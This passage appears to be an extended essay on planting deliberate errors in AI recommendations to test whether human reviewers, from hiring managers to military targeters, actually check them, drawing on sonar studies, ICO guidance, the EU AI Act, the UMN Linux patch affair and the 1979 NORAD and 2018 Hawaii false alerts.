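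An exercise two weeks earlier shows how hard it is to test whether people notice a missing consideration. Students training as Army strategists had to propose a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their proposals never mentioned Taiwan, and neither did the scenario or the AI. The lead facilitator noticed because he had run the exercise before and had seen students stop raising Taiwan once it dropped out of the news. A control cell that plants an omission needs an observer like him who knows what earlier groups thought of, because nothing in the exercise itself will reveal the omission.

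### From the exercise to real operations

Staff officers expect trickery in an exercise, much as pilots do in a simulator. They know that a detail the planners mention, such as a bridge, will probably matter later. But officers also learn from exercises to overlook oddities. Simulations often break down, and an officer who sees a battery in the wrong place may assume that the computer has frozen and carry on. The control cell can reduce this problem by telling players to report anything strange and answering either "treat it as real" or "ignore it, that's our fault".

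Wylie and Mackie (1972), in *Active Sonar Target Detection and Reporting*, measured how much the setting can change what the same people report. Over a week, 18 experienced US Navy sonar operators each spent three hours watching a realistic copy of their display. It showed 72 short sequences, 48 of them with a simulated target. Civilian researchers ran the sessions and asked the men to report what they would on a routine day at sea.

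When the men came back the following week, a Navy commander in uniform met them. He told them that they would now see recently acquired data, that the Navy's estimate of the Soviet threat depended on accurate reports, and that he couldn't discuss the details for security reasons. Their answer booklets had classification markings, but the sequences were the same as before.

The operators did much better in the second week. For one type of sonar signal, false reports fell by half and correct reports by only 4 per cent. For the other, false reports fell by 31 per cent and correct ones rose by 20 per cent. Wylie and Mackie calculated that d′ had risen by 35 per cent for the first type and 64 per cent for the second. In earlier studies, small payments meant to motivate people had changed how readily they reported a signal but not how well they could tell signals from noise. Part of the improvement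 may be practice, since every operator had the routine session first, but they had little to learn from because nobody had told them their results.

Staff will probably examine a planted error more carefully if it arrives while a visiting general is at the map table than if it arrives at 03:00 with nobody senior awake. Observers should record who was in the room. A controller who wants to know how the staff normally checks should plant errors when no visitors are there.

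Wylie and Mackie stress that a real peacetime watch would be worse than even their first week. The men in the experiment knew there were targets to find, and a false report had no consequences. On a ship, submarines are rare and a false report brings the operator to the captain's attention. Wylie and Mackie therefore believed operators at sea in peacetime reported much less readily. They expected war to reverse this and produce a large number of reports, many of them false, for officers with little practice in handling them.

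An exercise probably overstates how many errors a staff catches during routine work. It is much harder to say how the catch rate compares with that in war. Real danger would focus people's attention, but officers who have slept four hours a night for three weeks will miss errors that they would catch on the second morning of an exercise. A four-day exercise ends about when people start to get tired. Controllers can at least plant errors of equal difficulty on the first day and the last night, and see whether the catch rate falls.

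Whether people report an error they notice also depends on the consequences they expect. Wylie and Mackie asked 99 officers and 119 sonar operators from 20 destroyers to rank 17 situations, from routine peacetime duty to war. People were most willing to report a doubtful contact where they thought that missing it, or waiting for more evidence, would do the most harm. They agreed closely on those harms, but not on the harm of a false report. When ranking the situations by that harm, 55 per cent put the wartime situations at the top, 28 per cent put them at the bottom, and 17 per cent followed no pattern.

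A headquarters could run the same survey before an exercise by asking staff officers when they would hold up a plan because of a weak doubt. If their answers differ as widely, some doubts will never reach the commander, and the observers will know to look for them. Wylie and Mackie also feared that a captain who showed annoyance at false contacts would make operators keep quiet. The review after an exercise can have the same effect if it embarrasses the officer who objected to the depot plan. The review is better used to change procedures. Hunter and colleagues suggest, for example, that if many operators make the same mistake, the military could require a checklist for reviewing the AI's threat analysis.

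### When a unit learns the test

In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that officers who controlled nuclear missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency exam. Some had texted the answers to others. The Air Force first named 34 officers, and by the end of the month it had taken 92 of the base's roughly 190 launch officers off duty for cheating or for knowing about it and not reporting it.

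Deborah Lee James, the Secretary of the Air Force, said the officers had cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but they felt they needed 100 because commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote. High scores were normal, so they raised no suspicion. Investigators found the text messages by accident while looking into drug use.

Staff exercises can have the same problem if careers depend on them. A brigade commander whose next job depends on how the staff performs at the training centre has a strong reason to ask last month's brigade what the AI got wrong. The Air Force responded partly by making the monthly exams pass or fail, which removed the reward for a perfect score. A training centre could go further by giving the results on planted errors to the brigade commander but not to whoever decides on promotions.

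The event list is also an answer key, and many people can read it. If 40 controllers and role players have access, and each has a 1 per cent chance of letting something slip to a friend on the staff, the chance of at least one leak is 33 per cent. If only four people know which recommendations are flawed, it falls to 4 per cent. The planted errors should therefore go on a separate list. The role player who answers for the neighbouring brigade needs a script that mentions rocket trucks near a quarry, but doesn't need to know that the AI has wrongly placed them in a wood.

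## Consent, trust and punishment when reviewers are deceived

People who join a military exercise expect false reports, but a planted error deceives a manager during the ordinary work of approving an AI system's hiring recommendations. A recommendation may also concern an outsider, such as a job applicant, who never agreed to be part of a test. Regulators have written very little about whether and how an organisation may plant such errors.

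### Mystery shopping

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has come closest to recommending planted errors. Its 2019 blog post *Automated Decision Making*, by Binns and Gallo, repeated existing guidance that reviewers should not routinely apply a system's recommendations, and added that automation bias could make a supposedly human decision count as automated. The ICO's draft *Guidance on the AI auditing framework*, published in February 2020, listed "mystery shopping" among its controls. The term comes from retail, where companies send pretend customers to see how staff behave. An organisation would periodically supply misleading data that should lead the reviewer to disagree with the AI, and document the exercise.

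A tester can also plant the error one step earlier, in the data the AI reads. For example, a tester could invent an applicant with ten years' experience and tell the AI that the applicant has one. The AI rates the applicant red, and a manager who opens the CV should object. The test works only if the manager has the CV that shows ten years' experience. In the same draft, the ICO warns that a review may not be meaningful if reviewers can see only the data that the AI used.

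The ICO's current audit toolkit uses the same name for a different exercise. Its *Human review* page lists mystery shopping as an option in which "deliberately misleading information is provided if the human disagrees with the AI". Read literally, this means that the tester deceives the reviewer after the reviewer objects. For example, the manager says that a red applicant deserves an interview, and the tester falsely replies that the applicant lacks a required licence. The manager either goes back to the CV, which lists the licence, or gives in.

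A planted error tests whether reviewers object to bad advice, while the toolkit's exercise tests whether they stand by an objection. The exercise gives misleading information only to managers who disagree with a recommendation, so a manager who accepts every recommendation would never be tested. That makes the exercise useless for finding people who don't check.

The toolkit's wording may be a garbled copy of the 2020 sentence, which is very similar and gives the same purpose. But the ICO lists the exercise among precautions against reviewers who introduce their own errors, and in that context it makes some sense to test the people who override the AI. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers check the AI's recommendations should follow the 2020 version.

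Neither version appears in the section on human oversight in the ICO's published AI guidance. In March 2026, the ICO issued new draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for comment until the end of May. Its chapters on meaningful human involvement, safeguards and quality checks don't mention mystery shopping either. The guidance will feed into a code of practice that the ICO must now write. In *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* (2026), the law firm Burges Salmon expects the code later in 2026.

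In the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO asks organisations to have every decision assessed by a suitably trained person with authority to change the outcome, and to record how each assessment was done. Occasional spot-checks aren't enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. Another chapter, *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), suggests reviewing a sample of automated decisions by hand to look for bias. These measures produce records of reviews and evidence about the AI, but they don't show whether the reviewers would notice a wrong recommendation.

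Asking organisations whether they check AI output doesn't show that they do. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they checked its output and 2 per cent reported no oversight. But the employers whose hiring the ICO examined made similar claims and couldn't consistently support them.

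A company has a legal reason not to test whether its managers check AI recommendations. If UK law treats a decision as automated and the decision significantly affects someone, the company must tell that person about it, let them put their case, give them a human review if they ask for one, and let them contest the result, as the ICO explains in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026). If a company without these safeguards finds that its managers miss eight out of ten planted errors, the test has given it written evidence against itself that it would not otherwise have. The ICO could reduce this problem by promising to treat companies leniently if they test, find a failure and correct it. The company could also provide the safeguards and stop claiming that people make the decisions. The safeguards may protect applicants better than a manager who doesn't read their answers.

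### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must also enable those people to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to test whether overseers catch errors. A company could presumably meet its requirement on automation bias with a warning and some training material. That may not reduce the bias much, since students in Skitka's flight experiment who were told to verify every instruction still followed more than half of the wrong ones.

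The strictest rule in the article covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This might stop some errors, but it doesn't show how many either person would catch alone.

Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Planting errors would be one way to check that competence. The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes, so these rules don't bind the headquarters in the earlier examples.

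### The University of Minnesota and the Linux kernel

A well-known case of planting errors without reviewers' consent involved the kernel, the core of the open-source Linux operating system. Anyone can propose a patch, or change, to the kernel. Developers called maintainers review each patch and accept or reject it, much as an approver does with an AI's recommendation.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent Linux kernel maintainers patches that looked helpful but contained deliberate flaws, to find out whether such flaws could get through review. They used false identities, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. Nobody had asked the maintainers whether they would take part, although the researchers said they had meant to point out the flaw as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, before it went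 into the kernel.

The affair became public in April 2021, after more suspicious patches arrived from the university. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that Greg Kroah-Hartman, who oversees the stable version of the kernel, banned the whole university from contributing. He also planned to remove patches already accepted into the kernel, according to Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter*.

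Most of the people affected by the ban had nothing to do with the experiment. *A statement on the UMN mess* (Corbet, 2021) reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board said in April that the vast majority of the university's patches seemed to be in good faith, but someone still had to check them. The university had sent nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018. *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (LWN, 2021) describes the board's report, which covers all known patches the kernel had accepted from the researchers who ran the experiment. The experiment involved only a handful of patches, but reviewing 400 at 15 minutes each would have taken 100 hours of expert time.

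In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the university's computer science department apologised for the concern and extra work and called the project "inappropriately designed". It accepted the board's findings with one small correction. Kees Cook (2021), who had spoken for the board, thanked the researchers on the kernel's mailing list for the apology. The board recommended that patches get an internal review before submission and offered to work with researchers on a guide to good practice.

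The apology didn't settle whether the maintainers had been research subjects. A commenter on LWN complained that the university still denied they had been. The review process consisted of people reading patches, so the experiment used their time and risked embarrassing them, though the researchers may understandably have thought they were studying only the process. An organisation that plants errors in AI recommendations could make the same mistake by thinking that it is testing the approval step and not its staff.

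The case also shows why a tester needs a complete list of planted errors. When people learn of a deception, they will ask what else was false. A tester who can immediately answer "these 14 recommendations and no others" saves everyone from rechecking a year of work.

### Announcing the programme

The radiologists in the mammography study had agreed in writing to planted cases, and the phishing company's employees knew that exercises took place. The Minnesota researchers could similarly have asked a body the maintainers trusted, such as the advisory board, to announce that some patches over the next year would contain deliberate flaws, keep a list of those patches, and let maintainers opt out.

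An announced programme can find plenty of failures, since many of the phishing company's employees still clicked on imitation emails. A warning would probably have made maintainers more careful for a while, and the researchers might have objected that this would spoil the result. Letting maintainers opt out may distort the result more, because those who agree to a test may be the careful ones.

Consent means less at work than in a study. Radiologists could decline to join the mammography study, but an employee who thinks that refusing will harm their career isn't choosing freely. An employer should therefore agree the terms with staff or their representatives beforehand and not rely on a signature. Staff don't need to know the dates of the tests, but they do need to know what kinds of error the tester may plant, what the software records about them, who sees results with names on them, and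 what happens to someone who misses an error.

Managers will want a baseline from before reviewers know about the programme. An audit of last year's approvals would give them one without the deception of a secret first round of tests. They could also announce in January that tests will begin at some point during the year, then start them in September, when most people will have stopped thinking about it.

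Staff can't consent on behalf of the people whose files they handle. If a tester changes a real applicant's rating from green to red and nobody restores it, the applicant may lose a job. The tester should instead invent an applicant with excellent answers and a red rating, as the mammography team invented patient records. This would also test for the failure in the ICO's example, where a manager only glanced at the applicants rated red. If the manager chooses the invented applicant for an interview, the tester has to withdraw the application before it takes a real person's place.

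### Penalties for missing an error

There is a fair argument for punishing reviewers who miss planted errors. A careless approval usually harms someone other than the reviewer. When a manager rejects an applicant without reading the file, for example, the applicant loses a chance through no fault of their own. Colleagues who read every file may also resent people who finish in a tenth of the time and get the same pay. Staff might also ignore a test that has no consequences.

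The simplest objection is that a person's score on a few errors depends heavily on luck. An organisation can avoid this by scoring teams, but a team score can hide one person who approves everything. In 2020 the ICO suggested monitoring individuals for outliers and re-reviewing decisions if there was "one rogue reviewer", apparently with such people in mind. A low score could lead to a longer test instead of a penalty. In the earlier example of 300 officers, about 18 careful and 42 less careful ones would fail a test of ten errors. If those 60 then took the test of 30 errors, on average fewer than one careful officer would fail both.

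Penalties also conflict with the ICO's advice that reviewers should be confident nobody will penalise them for overriding the AI. Punishing only missed errors encourages needless overriding, while punishing false alarms as well penalises people for overriding. Reporting the team's overall rates of missed errors and false alarms avoids both problems.

People who fear punishment may also hide mistakes that they could still correct. A manager might confirm a rejection and realise two hours later that the AI had overlooked the applicant's licence. Reporting the mistake would put a miss on the manager's record, but only the applicant would be harmed if the manager said nothing. The company could count an error as caught if the reviewer reports it before the decision takes effect and before learning whether the error was planted. Reviewers couldn't exploit this rule by approving everything, because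 they would still have to find the errors.

American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and if they do so within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. People who review AI recommendations would plausibly also report their mistakes if they had similar protection, but they face less danger from those mistakes than pilots do and may have less reason to report them. Tying careers to test results can encourage cheating, as it did among missile officers at Malmstrom, whose scores affected promotion.

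The most serious objection is that managers set the workload and reviewers take the blame. Suppose a hiring manager has two eight-hour days to review 400 applications. If a proper review takes six minutes, the manager can review 160 of them, or 40 per cent. Forty of the applications are invented, with good answers and red ratings, and the manager catches 14. The workload accounts for about 24 of the 26 misses, because even someone who worked without a pause and never made a mistake would catch only about 16.

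A company should therefore check first whether workload explains the missed errors. In its 2020 draft, the ICO tells organisations to work out and document how long a meaningful review takes, and to reconsider staffing if people face too many decisions in too little time. A company that has done this can compare the time needed with the time available before it looks at who missed the errors. It can also give a lighter load to half of its reviewers, chosen at random, and see how many more errors they catch.

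Employers may reply that any careless reviewer can blame overwork. To test that excuse, they could let reviewers mark a recommendation as "not reviewed" and send it back. A reviewer who had that option but approved a recommendation unread has a weaker defence, provided the employer in practice accepts returned work without penalising them.

That leaves the reviewer who has plenty of time, fails the longer test, doesn't improve with training, and also misses the AI's real errors in an audit. Moving that person to other work would protect applicants, and the company could do it without deciding whether the cause was laziness, poor eyesight or a poor fit for the job.

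## Planting errors in live military command

American commanders already receive AI recommendations in real operations. Many come from Maven, which began in 2017 as a project to help analysts sift drone footage. According to Daily Tribune's *War, accelerated* (2026), it now combines satellite images, sensor data and reports from troops, detects threats and recommends ways to strike them. tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*, citing Reuters, reports that Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered in March 2026 that Maven become an official programme of the armed forces by the end of September. US forces had used it in thousands of strikes on Iran over the previous three weeks. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marines opened it to all their commands in October.

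Palantir, which makes Maven, says people still select and approve the targets. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives reason to doubt how closely they look. It cites Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who describes an army targeter clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the system had flagged each target. She says Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards. One person working round the clock would have 17 seconds for each of 5,000 targets, though many people presumably share the work. At a hearing in Washington in September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

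An exercise can show how targeters behave when they expect problems. Measuring how many flawed targets the same people accept on an ordinary night would require planting errors in the live system.

### Five conditions and three decisions

A live test has to meet five conditions:

1. The error stays hidden from the approver until the decision.
2. Someone intercepts it before anyone acts on it.
3. No other unit takes it as true.
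4. The real work doesn't suffer.
5. Someone with the authority to stop the test knows about it.

A resupply plan can leave hours of slack. For example, an officer reviews an AI draft at 09:00 that sends out 24 fuel trucks at 15:00, and the tester has changed the draft to show an outdated weight limit for the bridge on the south road. If the officer approves the plan, the software holds that order and sends the original, without the planted error. A person then has almost six hours to confirm that the drivers received the right order.

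People may still act before the officer approves the order. A transport company that can see the draft may start preparing its trucks for the south road, or the officer may phone the company while still reading. The tester should therefore alter only the copy on the officer's screen. The person who intercepts the order must also watch for instructions given by phone, which software won't hold back.

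A planted error is much harder to contain in a target nomination, which proposes a place or object for attack. Other people work from the same list, and a second unit may trust its own weak report because the planted entry seems to confirm it. The AI may also base later recommendations on the entry. Deleting the entry doesn't remove the copies in briefings and summaries. The risk grows as more units share one system. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

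Changing only the approver's screen would keep the false entry away from others, but it could lead to a strike on the wrong target. Suppose the screen describes a warehouse as an arms depot, while the shared record correctly lists it as a grain store. If the approver accepts and the hold fails, the strike goes to the grain store. Choosing a safer target makes the planted error less like the mistakes that matter. If the tester chose an empty field, for example, a failure would hurt nobody, but an approver who looked at one satellite picture would see that nothing was there.

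In an air-defence engagement, an operator may have 20 seconds to decide whether to fire at an approaching object. If the tester labels an airliner as a missile and the operator approves the launch, only software can stop it in time, and that software may also block a launch that is needed. Labelling a real missile as harmless would be worse. Inventing an object avoids both dangers, but the operator spends those seconds on it while a real missile may be on its way.

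| Condition | Resupply plan | Target nomination | Air-defence engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden until the decision | Yes | Yes, if colleagues don't see a different entry | Yes |
| Intercepted in time | Yes, with hours to spare | Probably for a fixed target, doubtful for a moving one | Only by software |
| No other unit believes it | Yes, if only one screen changes | Doubtful on a shared system | Doubtful, since batteries share what they see |
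| Real work doesn't suffer | A few minutes lost | A real target may wait | A real missile may get through |
| Someone with authority knows | Yes | Yes, if someone is on duty every shift | Yes, but with no time to act |

Only the resupply plan can meet all five conditions.

### Test data on the warning screens

In the early hours of 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), the US–Canadian command that warns of missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at the headquarters of the US bomber and missile forces. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD launched ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him.

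Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, later told his colleague Robert Gates about the phone calls he received that night. He was told of 250 missiles in the first call and 2,200 in the second. A minute before he meant to phone President Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was running on NORAD's computers as a test, and its data somehow crossed into the normal warning display. The Archive calls newspaper reports that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, also attributes the false alert to test data that inadvertently entered the live computers. Nobody established exactly how this happened. After four months of work, NORAD's commander, Hartinger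 (1980), wrote to the Air Force's chief of staff that investigators couldn't reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

Software that holds back planted errors after someone approves them may work in every rehearsal and still have a fault that nobody knows about. NORAD faced the same uncertainty when it tested on its live warning system. It built a separate copy of the system at another site, for $16 million, and stopped testing on the live one rather than rely on better precautions. In 1985, GAO told a congressional committee that the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

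The alarm ended because other sensors showed no missiles. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that staff used the same check in June 1980, when a faulty chip put false numbers of missiles into NORAD's messages. They say all the command posts recognised the error within minutes, partly because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A planted error must therefore never alter the source that would expose it, because that source is also the last protection if the error escapes the test.

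The chip caused so much trouble because NORAD constantly sent its command posts a message to check the lines, in the same format as a real attack warning but with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD then changed the format of the line checks so that they no longer looked like warnings. That was sensible, but a planted error has to look like a real recommendation, or it can't test whether approvers check the recommendations they receive.

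### "This is not a drill"

On 13 January 2018, phones, televisions and radios across Hawaii falsely warned of an incoming ballistic missile during a drill by the state's emergency agency. Wiley (2018) described the sequence of events for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of broadcasting and phone networks, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

The agency often ran missile drills without telling the officers who send the alerts. Its night shift had completed one that morning without trouble. The night supervisor decided to run another as the day shift took over at 08:00, because a change of shift is a difficult time to respond. The day supervisor mistakenly thought the drill was for the departing officers and wasn't there to supervise.

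At 08:05, the night supervisor called the day shift, pretending to be the US military's Pacific Command, and played a recording. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but also contained the words "this is not a drill", which belonged in the script for a real attack. Two of the three officers who heard it understood that it was an exercise. The third, who sat at the alert terminal, reported hearing only that it wasn't a drill, and sent a live alert at 08:07. Wiley could not judge whether this was true, because the officer had refused to speak to the FCC. The FCC's final report accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

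No second person had to approve the alert that officer sent by mistake. Staff used the same screen and login for tests and real alerts, and the software's only check for either was a prompt asking the officer to confirm. The agency stopped further transmission five minutes later, but it could not recall the messages people had already received, and staff had no correction ready. The official correction went out 38 minutes after the alert.

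Hawaii then required two officers to confirm every test and real alert, and suspended drills while it reviewed what had happened, according to the Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018). The agency also required that supervisors be told about every drill. KSL's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills* reports that the FCC recommended wording real alerts so that they are clearly distinguishable from tests, and letting fewer employees write or change drill messages.

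Limiting who can write test messages suits a programme of planted errors, but wording them clearly differently from real messages would let approvers spot the tests. One compromise is to label each planted item as a test for every other person and computer, but hide the label on the approver's screen. The label has to stay with the item when someone copies it into a slide or reads it out over the radio. In Hawaii, the recording opened and closed with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", and the employee who sent the alert still missed them.

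### Training only, or live where interception works

Hunter and colleagues would confine military reliance drills to training environments. They give the example of an operator who combines satellite data, intelligence and ground surveillance to detect hostile activity, with an AI that raises the alarm. For realism, they would make each drill long enough to test whether the operator stays vigilant. They rule out live drills in nuclear command, where they consider it extremely dangerous for an AI ever to mislead its user.

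Hunter's general rule, that the tester must be able to stop a drill before it does harm, is less strict. The tester should be less confident of stopping it in time when decisions are hurried, open-ended or irreversible, or when there are few safeguards. An air-defence engagement has nearly all of these features. A fuel plan approved six hours before the trucks leave is neither hurried nor irreversible, and it resembles Hunter's own example of a live drill, in which software stops doctors' emails from going out. The rule therefore seems to allow some live drills in a headquarters, although the paper's verdict on military drills doesn't.

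People who favour live planting can point to airports, which project images of guns onto bag scans, and to the hospital that hid invented patients' cancers among its mammograms. Those planted errors harmed nobody because there was no gun in the bag and no patient to treat. A planted error in a fuel plan concerns real trucks, so more must be done to intercept it before anyone acts on it.

Their better argument is that real AI errors already pass through live approvals with nobody waiting to intercept them. Suppose a commander reviews 3,333 recommendations, of which 100 contain planted errors and 2 per cent of the rest contain the AI's own. If the commander catches 60 per cent of each kind, about 26 of the AI's errors take effect. The commander also approves 40 planted errors, but if interception fails one time in 1,000, the expected number that take effect is 0.04. If the programme makes the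 commander just one percentage point better at catching the AI's errors, it prevents about 0.65 of them. On those figures, the programme would do more good than harm even if interception failed one time in 100.

This comparison assumes that planted and real errors do equal harm, and it leaves out who is responsible. Bombing a house because the AI was wrong is a terrible mistake, but few people would accept a force bombing one because its own tester had moved the coordinates to get better statistics. The tester also can't assume a failure rate of one in 1,000. Showing it would take about 3,000 rehearsals without a failure, by the rule of three. Software can run that many overnight, but people can't rehearse phone calls and shift changes nearly that fast. Hawaii's drill went wrong at a shift change, hours after the same drill had worked.

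Planting errors in live recommendations is therefore defensible for supply plans and similar decisions, where a failure would waste fuel and time. Hunter's restriction is right for targets and air defence. The events of 1979 strongly support it for nuclear warning, since aircraft were launched in response to a test that nobody even meant to hide.

### A hundred trials

Suppose that, to score one commander, the tester wants 100 planted errors and plants them in 3 per cent of recommendations. The commander must then review about 3,300 recommendations. At ten a day, with no days off, that takes 11 months.

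| Planted errors | Recommendations reviewed | Time at ten a day | 95% interval if the commander catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 333 | 33 days | 26% to 88% |
| 30 | 1,000 | 100 days | 41% to 77% |
| 100 | 3,333 | 333 days | 50% to 70% |

A commander who holds the post for two years would not have a usable score until nearly half that time had passed. The score would mix results from the commander's first weeks with results from the tenth month, and perhaps from two or three versions of the AI. In a nine-month deployment, the commander would go home before the test ended, after about 80 trials.

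Planting errors in 10 per cent of recommendations would cut the time to 100 days, but it would change what the test measures. The earlier bell-curve model assumes that an officer adjusts fully to how common errors are. Under that model, an officer who catches 25 per cent of the AI's errors when none are planted would catch about 40 per cent if errors were planted in 3 per cent of recommendations, and 57 per cent if they were planted in 10 per cent.

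The most senior approvers, whose mistakes matter most, are also the hardest to score. A general who approves two AI recommendations a day would need more than four and a half years to see 100 planted errors. The general's recommendations have also passed through more staff, so fewer of the AI's own errors remain.

Pooling results helps show how commanders do in general. Thirty brigade commanders, each reviewing ten recommendations a day, would together see 100 planted errors in 11 days. Each would have seen only three or four, far too few to judge any one commander. Even airport screeners often saw too few projected weapons for a reliable individual score. There are also few commanders at each level, and they know one another, so a tester who reported that two of the four brigades in a division did badly would come close to identifying their commanders.

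### When the enemy plants the error

A real enemy also feeds false information to an AI, for example through decoys or fake radio signals. In the example above, 100 of the 165 errors come from the tester, so about 61 per cent of the errors the commander notices are tests. An officer who finds a rocket battery in an impossible place may assume the tester put it there, reject the plan, and tell nobody. If the enemy faked the position, the convoy is safe, but the next brigade's staff doesn't learn about the deception.

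After the June 1980 alarms, Hart and Goldwater worried about a similar failure. They noticed some confusion at the command posts even after everyone knew the warning was false, and asked whether the same controllers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous data. Hawaii's alert raised a similar concern about the public. The FCC called it a cry of "wolf" that had damaged the credibility of real warnings.

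The tester can reduce this risk by staffing a desk at all hours where officers can describe an error they've found and ask whether it's a test. If it isn't, the intelligence staff should start looking for an explanation at once. The programme might then make a headquarters better at detecting deception, because officers would be in the habit of reporting oddities and could quickly find out which were tests. Officers will stop asking, though, if the desk takes an hour to reply.

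The planting software is itself a risk because it can change what a commander sees without the commander knowing, an ability that an enemy who broke into the network would want. A headquarters that installs it has to guard it as closely as its codes and should be able to switch it off entirely before a major operation.

### The duty to verify a target

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international armed conflicts requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is neither civilians nor a civilian object. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military manual requires feasible precautions to protect civilians.

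A planted target gives false information to someone who has a duty to verify targets. If the tester intercepts the approval, no attack takes place, so the approver has broken no rule about attacks. But the tester has deliberately made verification less reliable for a while, and if interception fails, the tester would struggle to argue that the force did everything feasible to verify the target. Lawyers would probably want to approve each planted target, which would slow the programme and increase the number of people who know about it.

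The same duty is also an argument for testing, because a commander who relies on approvers to verify targets should want to know whether they do. If they accept eight out of ten flawed targets in a test, the commander can no longer reasonably count their approval as verification and has to slow the process down or add another check. Some commanders may prefer not to test for that reason. The test doesn't have to use the live target list, because targeters can review flawed nominations on a system that isn't connected to any weapon.

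### Trust between commander and staff

A commander can't check everything and has to trust most of what the staff reports. If the chief of staff helps the tester by putting a false position into a morning briefing, the commander may wonder the next day whether the ammunition figures are real. The doubt could last for months and would be most harmful in a crisis, when the commander has no time to ask.

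Testers would limit the damage by altering only the AI's recommendation, never a report that a person has written or spoken. The commander would then have good reason to doubt the AI but no new reason to doubt the staff. This rule would also leave the sources unaltered, which a fair test requires. But it would prevent testing whether a commander spots an AI error that the staff has already repeated as its own conclusion, which is probably how many AI errors reach commanders.

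The commander should also agree to the programme when they take up the post, and know who can stop it. A superior officer could order it without asking the commander, but a commander who found out later might reasonably conclude that the superior was looking for grounds to remove them.

### Testing without touching live orders

Replaying old decisions avoids nearly all of these problems. The headquarters stores each AI recommendation with the reports that were available at the time. Weeks later, officers review some of them again in a training room, after the tester has added flaws to a few. No unit acts on what they approve, and the tester can give the flawed copy of a plan to some officers and the original to others.

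The US Navy has tested sonar software in this way. In earlier tests, two submarines hunted for each other at sea. *Assessing Submarine Sonar Performance Using Statistically Designed Tests*, by Khoury, Clutter and Lillard of the Institute for Defense Analyses, explains that in a decade these tests never showed a statistically significant improvement from one version of the software to the next. Every encounter differed, and no test compared two versions in the same conditions. Khoury and colleagues proposed playing recordings of real encounters to fleet sailors at a copy of the sonar console. They planned 120 runs, each with one operator and one recording. The median time to detect a submarine was 46 per cent shorter with the new version. Each operator reviewed up to six recordings, including one with no submarine to reveal false alarms, which served the same purpose as a sound control.

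The Navy used replays to compare software, but they can also test approvers. If 30 officers each review 20 old decisions, five of them flawed, the tester gets 150 trials with flawed decisions in a day. Khoury and colleagues also found that more experienced operators detected submarines faster, so replays can show differences between people, at least on average.

Replays leave out much of live duty. The sonar operators could use only one of the submarine's listening arrays at a time, but at sea they all run at once. An officer in a training room has no ringing phone and no general waiting for an answer. The officer also knows it's a test. The radiologists knew this in the laboratory too, and they missed far fewer cancers there than at work. Replays can show which flaws officers can't find even when they look, and which headquarters should worry most, but they will probably overstate how many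 errors officers catch on duty.

A parallel cell comes closer to live work. A second team receives the same reports and recommendations as the real staff, at the same time, over a one-way connection. The tester plants errors only in the second team's copy. The team works in real time, with the same confusion and night shifts, but its approvals can't reach a unit. NORAD's separate test site followed the same principle. The team must have no contact with the real staff, because someone could pass on a planted position in conversation.

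The cell needs 15 officers, five on each of three shifts, and the headquarters can't use them for anything else. Because they know their decisions don't matter, they may grow careless or treat the work as a puzzle. A headquarters could give the job to the team that takes over next month, which would need to learn the situation anyway. Exercises also trade realism for safety, but the cell follows a real war rather than one that controllers have to invent.

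A headquarters can also test only the staff and tell the commander about the planted errors in advance. Staff officers review far more recommendations than the commander does, so scores accumulate faster, and the commander can intercept any planted error that the staff approves. But the commander must then recognise each one among dozens of genuine plans, perhaps at the end of an 18-hour day, so the software should still hold any order based on a planted error, with the commander as a second safeguard. Commanders will also be tempted to warn their staff, because the staff's scores reflect on them, and the test doesn't show whether the commander checks recommendations.

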